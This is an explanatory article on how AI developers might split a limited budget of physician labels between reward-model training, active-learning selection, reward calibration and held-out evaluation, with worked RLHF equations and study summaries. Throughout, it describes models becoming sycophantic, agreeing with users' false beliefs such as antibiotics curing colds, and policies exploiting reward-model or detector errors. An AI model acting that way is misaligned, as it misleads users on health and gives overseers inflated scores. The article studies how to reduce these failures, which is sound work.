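# Allocating scarce expert labels between training, reward-model calibration and evaluation

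## What expert labels are and the four uses that compete for them

An expert label is a judgement of a language model's response by someone qualified to tell whether the response is right. For example, a physician might read two answers to a question about chest pain and pick the safer one, score a single answer, or write down what is wrong with it. Developers of AI assistants buy such labels to train and test their models, alongside far more judgements from ordinary raters and other AI models.

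Experts are especially useful against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Ordinary people often like sycophantic answers, and often fail to recognise them because doing so requires knowing that the user was wrong. But no developer can buy enough expert time to supervise all of training, so each has to choose where to use experts' judgements.

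### How judgements become behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the standard method, splits the rest of training into three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good answers written by people. In the second, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these picks to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. It is usually adapted from a language model. The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy (a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability), produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm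 makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Before release, developers run the finished policy on test prompts, and people or AI judges score the responses. An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to score responses.

Raters compare answers because people find it much easier to pick the better of two than to write an ideal one. But a pick is only relative, and Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, that both responses in a pair can be wrong. The preferred one is then just the less bad of the two.

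The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)} = r_A - r_B .$$

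The log-odds of the preference equal the difference in reward. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the reward gap that fits them is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A 75% preference needs a gap of about 1.10, and an even split needs none. Adding ten points to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, because only the gaps matter. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. The fit doesn't depend on why a rater picked A, so it treats a preference for the accurate answer the same way as a preference for the flattering one.

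Reinforcement learning then maximises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the policy that fine-tuning produced:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the fine-tuned policy. The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. The exact solution multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. (Real training only approximates this.)

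A mild bias can therefore become a strong one in the trained policy when $\tau$ is small. Suppose a policy agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects the user half the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.41 above every correcting one, as it would if raters preferred agreement 60% of the time. With $\tau = 1$, the trained policy agrees 60% of the time. With $\tau = 0.2$ it agrees 88% of the time, and with $\tau = 0.1$, 98%.

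Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* ("RLHF" is the common abbreviation for the whole procedure). Under light optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones on prompts where the user is wrong. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create that gap. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters, the gap's direction depends on the average log-odds over those pairs, so a few pairs that raters decide overwhelmingly for the correction can outweigh many that lean slightly the other way.

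In the worked example, the reward model reproduced the raters' taste exactly, and the problem was the taste itself. Reward models also make errors of their own because developers fit them to a limited number of comparisons, and training moves the policy toward responses the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation means training against a reward model past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the model's scores keep rising. The KL penalty slows this down but does not correct the scores.

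### Why ordinary raters reward agreement

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy only on prompts that signal a false belief, as the probability that the policy endorses that belief. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, uses a somewhat broader definition that counts any claim, preference or self-assessment the model validates when it should have corrected or qualified it. Under both definitions, the labeller has to know whether the user is right, and medical or legal training helps with that. Such training presumably helps less with plain flattery, which non-experts can recognise and which *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats as a separate behaviour from agreement with false claims.

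Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer a wrong answer that agrees with the user. The rater may find it kinder, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and pick the response that matches it. Shared misconceptions should do the most damage when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that separate labellers would produce less sycophantic models. Lambert raises the same question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman. He notes that separate labelling is difficult in a conversation of several turns, because someone has to choose a response on the spot for the conversation to continue.

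Experiments with users also support this. Across the two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran one model under four sets of instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with it. When repeatedly challenged on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model with no special instructions. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, but they did not rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the model with no special instructions. These users may therefore have disliked being contradicted more than not being praised.

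The comparisons that developers train on show a weaker and less consistent tilt toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how agreeable each response was in three public datasets. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and much of this margin came from cases where the user was right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the margins differed in direction. They were +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, +3.4 in HH-RLHF, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. The tilt evidently depends on who does the labelling and what the developer asks of them.

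A qualified third party has no need to save face and is less likely to share the misconception. Expertise seems to matter a good deal, because independence alone is not enough. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues asked 94 lay adults to rate chatbot replies to other people's accounts of distress. Two clinically trained raters had marked where a reply endorsed the writer's version of events. By majority vote, the lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked. They also found the replies about equally helpful whether the chatbot played a friend or a therapist, although it endorsed the writer's version more as a friend. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd raters likewise gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 components of empathy.

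Expert judgement is noisy too. Chi's two clinical raters agreed only modestly about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts agree more on concrete decisions. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), physicians decided whether a patient could stay at home, needed a visit or needed a test, and individual physicians matched the majority of three about 90% of the time.

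### What an expert label costs

Gourabathina and colleagues paid their ten physicians $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers, advertises average pay of $90 an hour across all its fields. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that an ordinary comparison costs about $1.30 to $1.55. Lambert puts human preference labels in 2026 at about $1 to more than $10 each, and labels from an AI model at under one cent.

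Expert time may be a tighter limit than money. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians worked 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 usable rubrics, which are written guides to what a good answer must contain. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The ten licensed physicians behind *ProMedical* (2026) spent around half an hour on each preference comparison because they checked both responses against detailed criteria. They received $4 per comparison; at Gourabathina's American rate, the same half hour would have cost $100. The price of careful expert work therefore varies much more between projects than the time it takes. A quick verdict without criteria would presumably take a fraction of either time. Money does not always bring more people, either. Lambert describes the firms that supply raters as short of staff, with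 sought-after fields such as mathematics and coding booked weeks ahead.

### One budget, four places to spend it

In an invented example, a team building a medical assistant has 200,000 comparisons from ordinary raters and can afford 3,000 labels from physicians. In 20,000 of the ordinary comparisons, the user states something false, such as that antibiotics cure a cold, and one response agrees while the other corrects it. Raters prefer the agreeing response in 12,000 of these comparisons (60%) and the correction in the other 8,000.

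At 18 to 30 minutes each, the physicians' labels would take 900 to 1,500 hours and, at $200 an hour, cost $180,000 to $300,000. The 200,000 ordinary comparisons would cost about the same, roughly $260,000 to $310,000, even though there are 67 times as many of them.

The 60% is made up but plausible. Excluding ties, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' counts imply that the preferred response was the more agreeable one in about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment, though the user was right in many of those pairs. The assumption that the team knows which 20,000 comparisons contain a false claim is less realistic, because finding them would take some expertise.

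The team can use the physicians most directly by having them compare pairs of responses and adding their picks to the reward model's training data. The policy is then trained on the reward model's scores, so the physicians' judgements change how it behaves.

Alternatively, the team can use cheaper judges to choose the items. Several AI models, or several ordinary raters, judge the pairs in the pool, and the team sends the physicians only the pairs on which these judges disagree. This is a form of active learning, which means choosing what to label by how informative the label is likely to be. Lambert describes related research in which the hard items go to humans and the rest to AI models. The labels still go into the reward data to change the model's behaviour, and the team hopes each label will change it more. The method fails when the cheaper judges share an error. If they all treat antibiotics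 as a cure for colds, they all prefer the response that agrees, and no physician sees the pair.

Correction comes later, after the team has fitted the reward model and before reinforcement learning begins. Physicians judge responses that already have a score, and the team estimates how far the reward model overrates agreement and subtracts that amount. This changes the scoring even on prompts that no physician has looked at. If the bias is about the same size everywhere, estimating it should take far fewer labels than teaching the reward model the medicine case by case. But a single deduction will be too large for some topics and too small for others if the bias varies a lot between them.

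The team can instead keep the labels out of training and use them for a held-out evaluation, a test used only to measure the finished model. With the 3,000 labels, the team can estimate how often the assistant goes along with a false claim and how reliable that estimate is. The results make a difference only if somebody acts on them, preferably before release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update over sycophancy after it had already reached users.

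Some labels can serve two uses. A physician's verdict on a split pair can serve as reward data and, with care, also help estimate the reward model's bias, although split pairs are not a fair sample of all pairs. But a label in the held-out test has to stay there, because once the team has trained on an item, a good result on it may only reflect that the model saw it in training.

The word "calibration" causes some confusion because it applies to both training and measurement. It means adjusting a model's scores so that they match expert judgements on average, and a team can do it to a reward model or to an AI judge. Calibrating the reward model changes what the policy trains on, while calibrating the judge changes the evaluation result but not the assistant's behaviour. Much of the recent work with experts concerns measurement and starts by checking how far the judge can be trusted. Bhattacharjee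 and colleagues compared their grader with labels that five experts had settled on for 99 held-out items, and it matched 92.9% of them. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 for agreement between an AI judge and six medical experts.

Figures like these do not carry over to training. An AI judge that misses some sycophantic answers underestimates how common they are, but a team with enough expert labels can estimate the shortfall and add it back. When a reward model makes the same mistakes, reinforcement learning makes the responses it overrates more common. Shapira and colleagues propose using an automatic detector of agreement to penalise sycophantic responses during training, but they warn that any practical detector is noisy and that optimising against it risks exploiting its systematic errors. A 93% match with experts on responses that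 were not optimised against the grader is therefore weak evidence of how often the two would agree after such optimisation.

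## Putting expert labels directly into the reward data

The case for adding physicians' picks to the reward data is that a policy learns whatever its reward favours. The team may discover a problem from expert judgements kept out of training, but the model stays the same until someone changes its data, reward or training.

Shapira and colleagues tested how closely behaviour follows reward. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 responses to each that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several new responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple way to optimise against a reward model without training. As they sampled more responses, the selected response agreed with the user more often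 on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often where it scored correction higher.

So the same optimisation that spreads sycophancy will reduce it once the reward gap changes sign, which is why a training label could be so valuable. Because the reward model scores every response the policy produces during reinforcement learning, one label can affect far more responses than the physician reads.

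### A few good labels or many cheap ones

How much to spend on each label depends on how many labels training needs. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) describes an AI that takes too many actions for humans to assess them all, though they could assess any one given enough time. He thinks this case is more central than the one people usually imagine, an AI whose actions no human could ever understand. The developer then has to set a budget per action, and the practical question is how much oversight quality that budget buys. For the medical team, a physician can probably settle almost any question about antibiotics in half an hour, but the team can't afford half an hour for each of 200,000 comparisons.

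Shlegeris adds that if larger models learn from fewer samples in reinforcement learning, the best strategy might be to buy "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use today. He presents this as a neglected possibility rather than a forecast, and asks for research on the trade-off. He also distinguishes having too few labels from getting them too late. Slow labels are a problem when the policy keeps changing during training, because by the time the physicians report back, it may no longer produce the kind of response they judged.

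Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off on a simpler problem. They used seven datasets of yes/no questions covering reading comprehension, common sense, science and grammar. A good label was the dataset's correct answer and cost $1 in notional money. A weak label cost $0.10 and came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which they had first trained on the task. The learner was Llama-3 8B, a model with 16 times as many parameters. It trained on the weak labels first and the good ones afterwards. Averaged over three of the datasets, the best purchases were:

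| Budget | Best share of labels that are weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With very little money, the team can't buy enough labels of any kind, and every dollar does most good spent on weak ones. In the middle range, it pays to buy weak labels until the model has learned most of what they can teach, then switch to good ones. At $257, nine labels in ten were weak, but they took only about half of the money. From around $1,000 upwards, nearly all of the budget should go on good labels. (At $1,025, the weak labels in the best mix cost about 4% of it.)

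On this scale, 3,000 expert labels correspond to a $3,000 budget, well into the range where good labels alone did best. The price ratio is different here, since a careful physician's comparison costs roughly 40 to 75 times as much as an ordinary one. However, Mallen and Belrose also tried weak labels at half and at a hundredth of the price of good ones, and found that the overall pattern changed little.

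A bigger difference is that their weak labels were right more often than not, which is why large numbers of them helped. In the medical team's 20,000 comparisons where the user makes a false claim, ordinary raters pick the wrong response 60% of the time, so more of these labels would make the reward model worse, however little they cost. Ordinary raters are presumably still good value on the other 180,000 comparisons.

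Mallen and Belrose's results with larger models fit Shlegeris's suggestion. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, either 256 or 1,024 good examples brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but did not reliably bring out what the 8B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's earlier training may have made the task especially easy for GPT-4o-mini. Another limitation is that they studied classification, and reinforcement learning may well need more data.

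They think the models had already learned most of the answers in pretraining, and that the labels mainly trained them to give those answers. If reward models work the same way, a model will already have learned that antibiotics fail against colds, and a physician's label only has to train it to score the true answer higher. This seems to be the best reason to hope that a few thousand labels could have a large effect.

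### Written answers or comparisons

Experts can also contribute at an earlier stage, by writing model answers for supervised fine-tuning. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) compared ways of splitting an annotation budget between written answers and preference comparisons. They ran over 1,000 training runs, with 100 to 20,000 examples per task and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. With fewer than 1,000 examples, written answers alone did best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend most of the budget on comparisons, often about three for each written answer. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of the budget going to written answers did as well as 20,000 with three quarters going to them.

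Leaving out written answers altogether was a mistake, particularly in mathematics. The untuned model usually gave only the final answer. Training on comparisons alone got it to show some steps, but it did not learn the exact format requested, and its results hardly improved. Using less than 10% of the budget for written answers fixed this and improved results on a school mathematics test by 15–20%.

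In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for the best split more systematically. They trained Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. For each model and budget size, they tried putting 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the budget into written answers and the rest into the second stage, which was either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model or automatic checker.

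Wang and colleagues found no single best ratio. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, most tasks had a band of splits, covering 55–75% of the possible range, that stayed within 10% of the best result. That is a loose standard, since a model that could have scored 80% would still meet it with 72%. But the location of the band carried over well from small models to large ones. Using the middle of the smallest model's band for a larger model gave a result within 5% of the larger model's best in 94.3% of cases. An even split was much less reliable. For helpfulness with Llama models, it came within 5% of the best only 20% of the time, compared with 95% for splits taken from the small model. Trying all five splits on a 1-billion-parameter model took about as much computing time as one run at 8 billion.

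The medical team's 3,000 labels are too many for the advice to buy only written answers to apply, and too few for Wang and colleagues' main analysis, which starts at 5,000 because results below that were noisy. Both groups also started from models with no training on the task, whereas the medical team already has a fine-tuned policy and 200,000 comparisons. Comparisons therefore look like the better purchase, especially as Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human-written answer costs up to twice as much. But if the policy hardly ever corrects users, a few hundred written corrections could be more useful than the same number of comparisons, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the policy produces. Neither group measured sycophancy, so this is an inference from other skills.

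### The dilution problem

The main objection to putting expert labels in the reward data is that the ordinary labels will drown them out. In the invented example, raters preferred agreement in 12,000 of the 20,000 comparisons that contain a false claim. Suppose that physicians prefer the agreeing response only 5% of the time, and that the team adds all 3,000 of their labels to this pool. The share of labels favouring agreement becomes

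$$\frac{12{,}000 + 0.05 \times 3{,}000}{20{,}000 + 3{,}000} = \frac{12{,}150}{23{,}000} \approx 53\%.$$

After the whole expert budget has gone, the reward still favours agreement. In general, if ordinary raters choose agreement with frequency $p$ in $N$ comparisons, and experts choose it with frequency $e$ in $n$ comparisons that each count $w$ times, the two sides balance when

$$n\,w\,(0.5 - e) = N\,(p - 0.5).$$

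With the team's numbers, that takes about 4,450 labels at normal weight, or 3,000 labels weighted about 1.5 times. The number needed depends heavily on how biased the ordinary raters are. If they preferred agreement 55% of the time, about 2,200 expert labels would be enough, but at 65% it would take about 6,700. Expert error matters less. If physicians chose agreement 10% of the time instead of 5%, the break-even point would rise from 4,450 to 5,000.

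A standard reward model pools votes in roughly this way when its inputs don't include who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. They prove that, given unlimited data on every pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. With only one agreeing and one correcting response, this reduces to a majority vote, in which a physician's vote counts no more than anyone else's.

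Adding the expert labels cuts the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.11, although the reward still favours agreement. Reinforcement learning amplifies this gap. With $\tau = 0.1$, a policy that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 98% of the time under the reward from the original data, and 76% of the time with the expert labels included. That is a large improvement, but still a bad result for a medical assistant.

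The calculation also treats all 20,000 comparisons as if they were about the same question, so it leaves out how the reward model generalises between prompts. Suppose the physicians' labels cover 3,000 new prompts and the reward model learns about each prompt separately. It would then score correction well above agreement on those 3,000, but still score agreement higher on the other 20,000. The average reward gap over all 23,000 would be slightly below zero, because a 95–5 verdict has log-odds of about 2.94, roughly seven times those of a 60–40 verdict. By the average log-odds condition that Shapira and colleagues derived for light optimisation, sycophancy should therefore fall overall, but the reduction would come entirely from the prompts the physicians labelled, with no change on the others.

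Real reward models lie in between, and generalisation could help or hurt. If the model learns that physicians reward accuracy, it may apply this to claims they never saw. If the physicians' prompts differ from the rest, perhaps by being longer or more clinical, it may instead learn to reward correction only on prompts of that kind. The 180,000 comparisons outside the pool may also teach it to favour agreeable answers in general, which could raise its scores for answers that agree with false claims.

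Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring responses that agree with the user can increase sycophancy, even when responses that correct the user score higher on average. Physicians' labels may therefore be more useful on the agreeing responses that the reward model scores highest than on typical ones.

### Making each label count for more

A team can respond to dilution without buying more labels. The table compares several ways of using the 3,000 labels under the same simple model as before, which assumes one reward gap for all prompts.

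| Use of the 3,000 labels | Preference for agreement in the data | Agreement after training ($\tau = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 98% |
| Add them | 53% | 76% |
| Add them, counting each three times | 43% | 5% |
| Replace ordinary labels on 3,000 random pairs | 52% | 67% |
| Replace 3,000 ordinary labels that favoured agreement | 46% | 15% |

Weighting is the easiest of these, since it takes one extra number in the training code. A weight of 1.5 only balances the expert labels against the labels that conflict with them, so a team would want to go well beyond it. But weighting amplifies the experts' mistakes and quirks along with their knowledge. At a weight of ten, 3,000 labels from perhaps a dozen physicians would count for more than 20,000 from everyone else, and the reward model might learn those physicians' preferences in phrasing as well as their medical judgment.

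A more refined approach uses the trusted labels to decide how much each ordinary label should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, train a reward model on ordinary comparisons and calculate how its error on a small trusted set would change if each comparison counted slightly more or less. They adjust the weights accordingly and repeat. In one experiment, the ordinary data were about 155,000 votes by members of the public, and the trusted set held 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, judged by qualified annotators or checked for correctness. With equal weights, the reward model's loss on held-out comparisons like those in the trusted set was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557.

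They also tested whether trusted comparisons are more useful as training data or for setting the weights. Starting with 33,000 public votes, they added trusted sets of several sizes, from about 1,700 comparisons to all 6,796. At every size, it worked best to keep 250 comparisons for setting the weights and train on the rest. For the medical team, that would mean holding back fewer than a tenth of its expert labels.

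The method needs some ordinary labels that favor the right response, and the team has these in the 8,000 comparisons where raters preferred the correction. Driss and colleagues measured how well the reward model predicted held-out preferences, and their results show that using a small trusted set as a guide can make ordinary data much more useful. But they did not train a policy on the reward model, so their results don't show how much less sycophantic the resulting assistant would be.

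Replacing an ordinary rater's label with a physician's removes a bad vote as well as adding a good one. If physicians relabel pairs at random and the team discards the old labels, the break-even point drops from about 4,450 labels to 3,640. If they relabel only pairs where the ordinary rater chose the agreeing response, it drops to about 2,100, well within the budget. But the 5% figure may be too optimistic for those pairs, since raters sometimes choose the agreeing response because the correction is rude or badly written, and some physicians may do the same.

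Replacement also requires the team to know which comparisons contain a false claim. A team that knew this, and could tell which response corrected the claim, could flip the 12,000 bad labels itself and save the physicians for other work. It could also delete all 20,000 ordinary labels and train only on the expert ones in this area, but it would lose whatever the ordinary labels captured about clarity and tone. Without that knowledge, the team could use a partial substitute from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They used it to detect conflicts between two labelling criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. A response that ordinary raters like and physicians reject should also get a wide range, and the team could then penalise it or examine it more closely.

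The remaining option is to concentrate the labels in one subject. At the assumed rates, experts outvote ordinary raters once they supply more than about 22 labels for every 100 ordinary ones. The team's 3,000 labels are therefore enough to outvote ordinary raters in any subject with fewer than 13,500 of the false-claim comparisons. If the team uses them all on infections and antibiotics, and that subject has 5,000 of the comparisons, the preference for agreement there falls from 60% to 39%. For an assistant that advises on many subjects, this makes sense if errors in one subject are much more dangerous than errors in the others.

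Here too, other subjects benefit only if the reward model generalises, and there is little evidence on whether it does. Wang and colleagues always trained and tested on the same kind of task, and they describe transfer from broader training data as an open question. Driss and colleagues also tested on comparisons similar to those in their trusted set. A team that concentrates its labels on one subject would have to test generalisation itself. For example, if it had trained a reward model on physicians' labels about antibiotics, it could have physicians label a few hundred pairs about heart disease and check whether the model ranks those correctly too.

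## Sending experts the items on which raters or models disagree

A team that concentrates its labels on one subject still picks pairs at random within it. Active learning instead chooses each pair, using cheap scores to predict which labels would change the reward model most. If the reward model already scores the correction far above the agreeing answer, a physician who spends half an hour on the pair will probably just confirm that ranking. If the reward model scores the two answers almost equally, or an AI judge ranks them in the opposite order, the physician's label has a good chance of changing the reward model.

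### How the selection rules work

The simplest rule is to send experts the pairs of responses about which the reward model is least certain. The team uses the two responses' scores to compute the probability $p$ that a rater would prefer the first, then picks the pairs with $p$ closest to 0.5. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare eight selection rules, including this one, which they call entropy sampling. The rule can fill a batch with near-copies. For example, forty pairs about antibiotics for colds may all have $p$ near 0.5, even though verdicts on the first five would settle the rest.

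Shen and colleagues recommend a rule from classical experimental design that also takes variety into account. It uses the Fisher information of a batch, which measures how precisely the labels would pin down the weights in the reward model's last layer:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$, which are the numbers the reward model feeds into its last layer. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for an even split, 0.24 at 60% and 0.05 at 95%. The matrix $d_i d_i^{\top}$ records the direction in which the two responses differ. The team picks the batch that gives $\mathcal{I}$ the largest determinant, a criterion called D-optimality. Near-duplicate pairs add little to the determinant because their responses differ in nearly the same direction. The team trains the reward model on the labels it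 has, computes $p$ and $d$ for every unlabelled pair, chooses a batch, pays for the labels, retrains and repeats.

A different approach is to train several models and see where they disagree. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) puts a set of small networks on top of one shared language model, and each network scores responses separately. If the scores for a response average $r$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, its plausible range runs from $r - \beta\sigma$ to $r + \beta\sigma$, where the team chooses $\beta$. Comparing the ranges of two responses gives a highest and a lowest plausible value of $p$. One rule, InfoMax, picks the pair with the largest gap between these two values.

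Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the width of the range for the reward gap is a poor guide to which pairs to label. If the whole range lies above zero, the team already knows which response raters prefer, however wide the range is. Zhao and Jun therefore query pairs whose range includes zero, and report that this takes fewer labels than existing methods on both real and synthetic preference data.

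These rules would treat the medical team's problem differently. A reward model trained on its 20,000 false-claim comparisons may estimate, with little uncertainty, that raters prefer agreement about 60% of the time. Entropy sampling would still pick those pairs, since 60% is close to 50%. Sampling by ensemble disagreement might not, because the members would all have learned the same 60%. Zhao and Jun's rule would probably skip them too, because a narrow range around a gap of 0.41 excludes zero.

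A more basic problem is that $p$ predicts what ordinary raters would prefer, not whether they are right. If 95% of raters share a misconception about a pair, entropy sampling ranks that pair well below one where 60% share it, although the first error does more damage.

Routing methods decide who should label each item as well as which items matter. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a router called HyPER. It uses a model trained to predict how good a reward model would be if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels, then searches for the mixture with the best prediction. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes another router, QUORUM, which divides a fixed budget between human and AI annotators and can collect several judgements of the same item.

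### How much selection has saved

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports matching full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The method then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label. At the top of the ranking, the reward model and GPT-4o clearly agree. At the very bottom, the reward model contradicts GPT-4o's label so strongly that the method flips it without human review. People label pairs from just above those flipped. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels from the upper part of the ranking, and the cycle repeats.

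Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, which has 161,000 comparisons, and TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. With humans labelling 6% of the comparisons, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With humans labelling 7%, accuracy on TL;DR rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen labels on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those the model gave before preference training. On HH-RLHF, the fine-tuned model won 58.1% of the time, against 55.7% when humans labelled the whole dataset and 52.5% when the human labels were chosen at random. On TL;DR, the figures were 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.8%.

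The claim holds in the experiment, but the setup favoured the method. Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels. They used ordinary raters' labels from the existing datasets, and altered them first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They reasoned that mistaken human labels tend to be among the hard items that the method sends to people. But the resulting labels all matched one reward model's preferences, which should make them unusually easy for another reward model to learn. Physicians' verdicts may be harder to learn. The percentages also amount to many labels, since 6% of 161,000 is about 9,700, three times the medical team's budget.

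In one of their control experiments, they neither repeated the human labels nor dropped doubtful AI labels, and five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both steps, accuracy reached 87.7%. Choosing the right items evidently achieved very little until the chosen labels also carried more weight relative to the AI labels.

Sycophancy might make the automatic flipping harmful. If GPT-4o usually favoured agreement on some topic, the reward model would learn to prefer agreement. The few pairs where GPT-4o had sided with the correction would then rank at the bottom, and the method would flip them to favour agreement. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample from the top of the ranking, but it is under 0.1% of the data, or at most 200 of the medical team's 200,000 comparisons. Perhaps 20 of those would contain a false claim. Even if the physicians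 rejected 12 of the 20, the overall agreement rate would fall by only six percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

Miranda and colleagues report a more modest gain from routing. They collected 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels, then used their routing method, HyPER, to choose mixtures of the two. Reward models trained on these mixtures scored 7–13% better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than those trained on either kind of label alone. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, the gain was 2–3%. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. These results are for human labels in general, so they don't show how much more a team would gain by routing the same items to experts.

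In ActiveUltraFeedback, an AI judge supplied all the labels. For each prompt, Melikidze and colleagues generated answers from 30 open models and compared rules for choosing which two the judge should label. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once as a policy and once as a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

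| Rule | Pair it chooses | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that are probably good | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One probably good, one probably bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

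Entropy sampling, which selects uncertain pairs, produced a worse policy than random selection. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the gain fell just short of the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. The best rules did almost the opposite, selecting pairs with a large difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues think a clear difference gives a less noisy signal than a comparison between two similarly strong answers.

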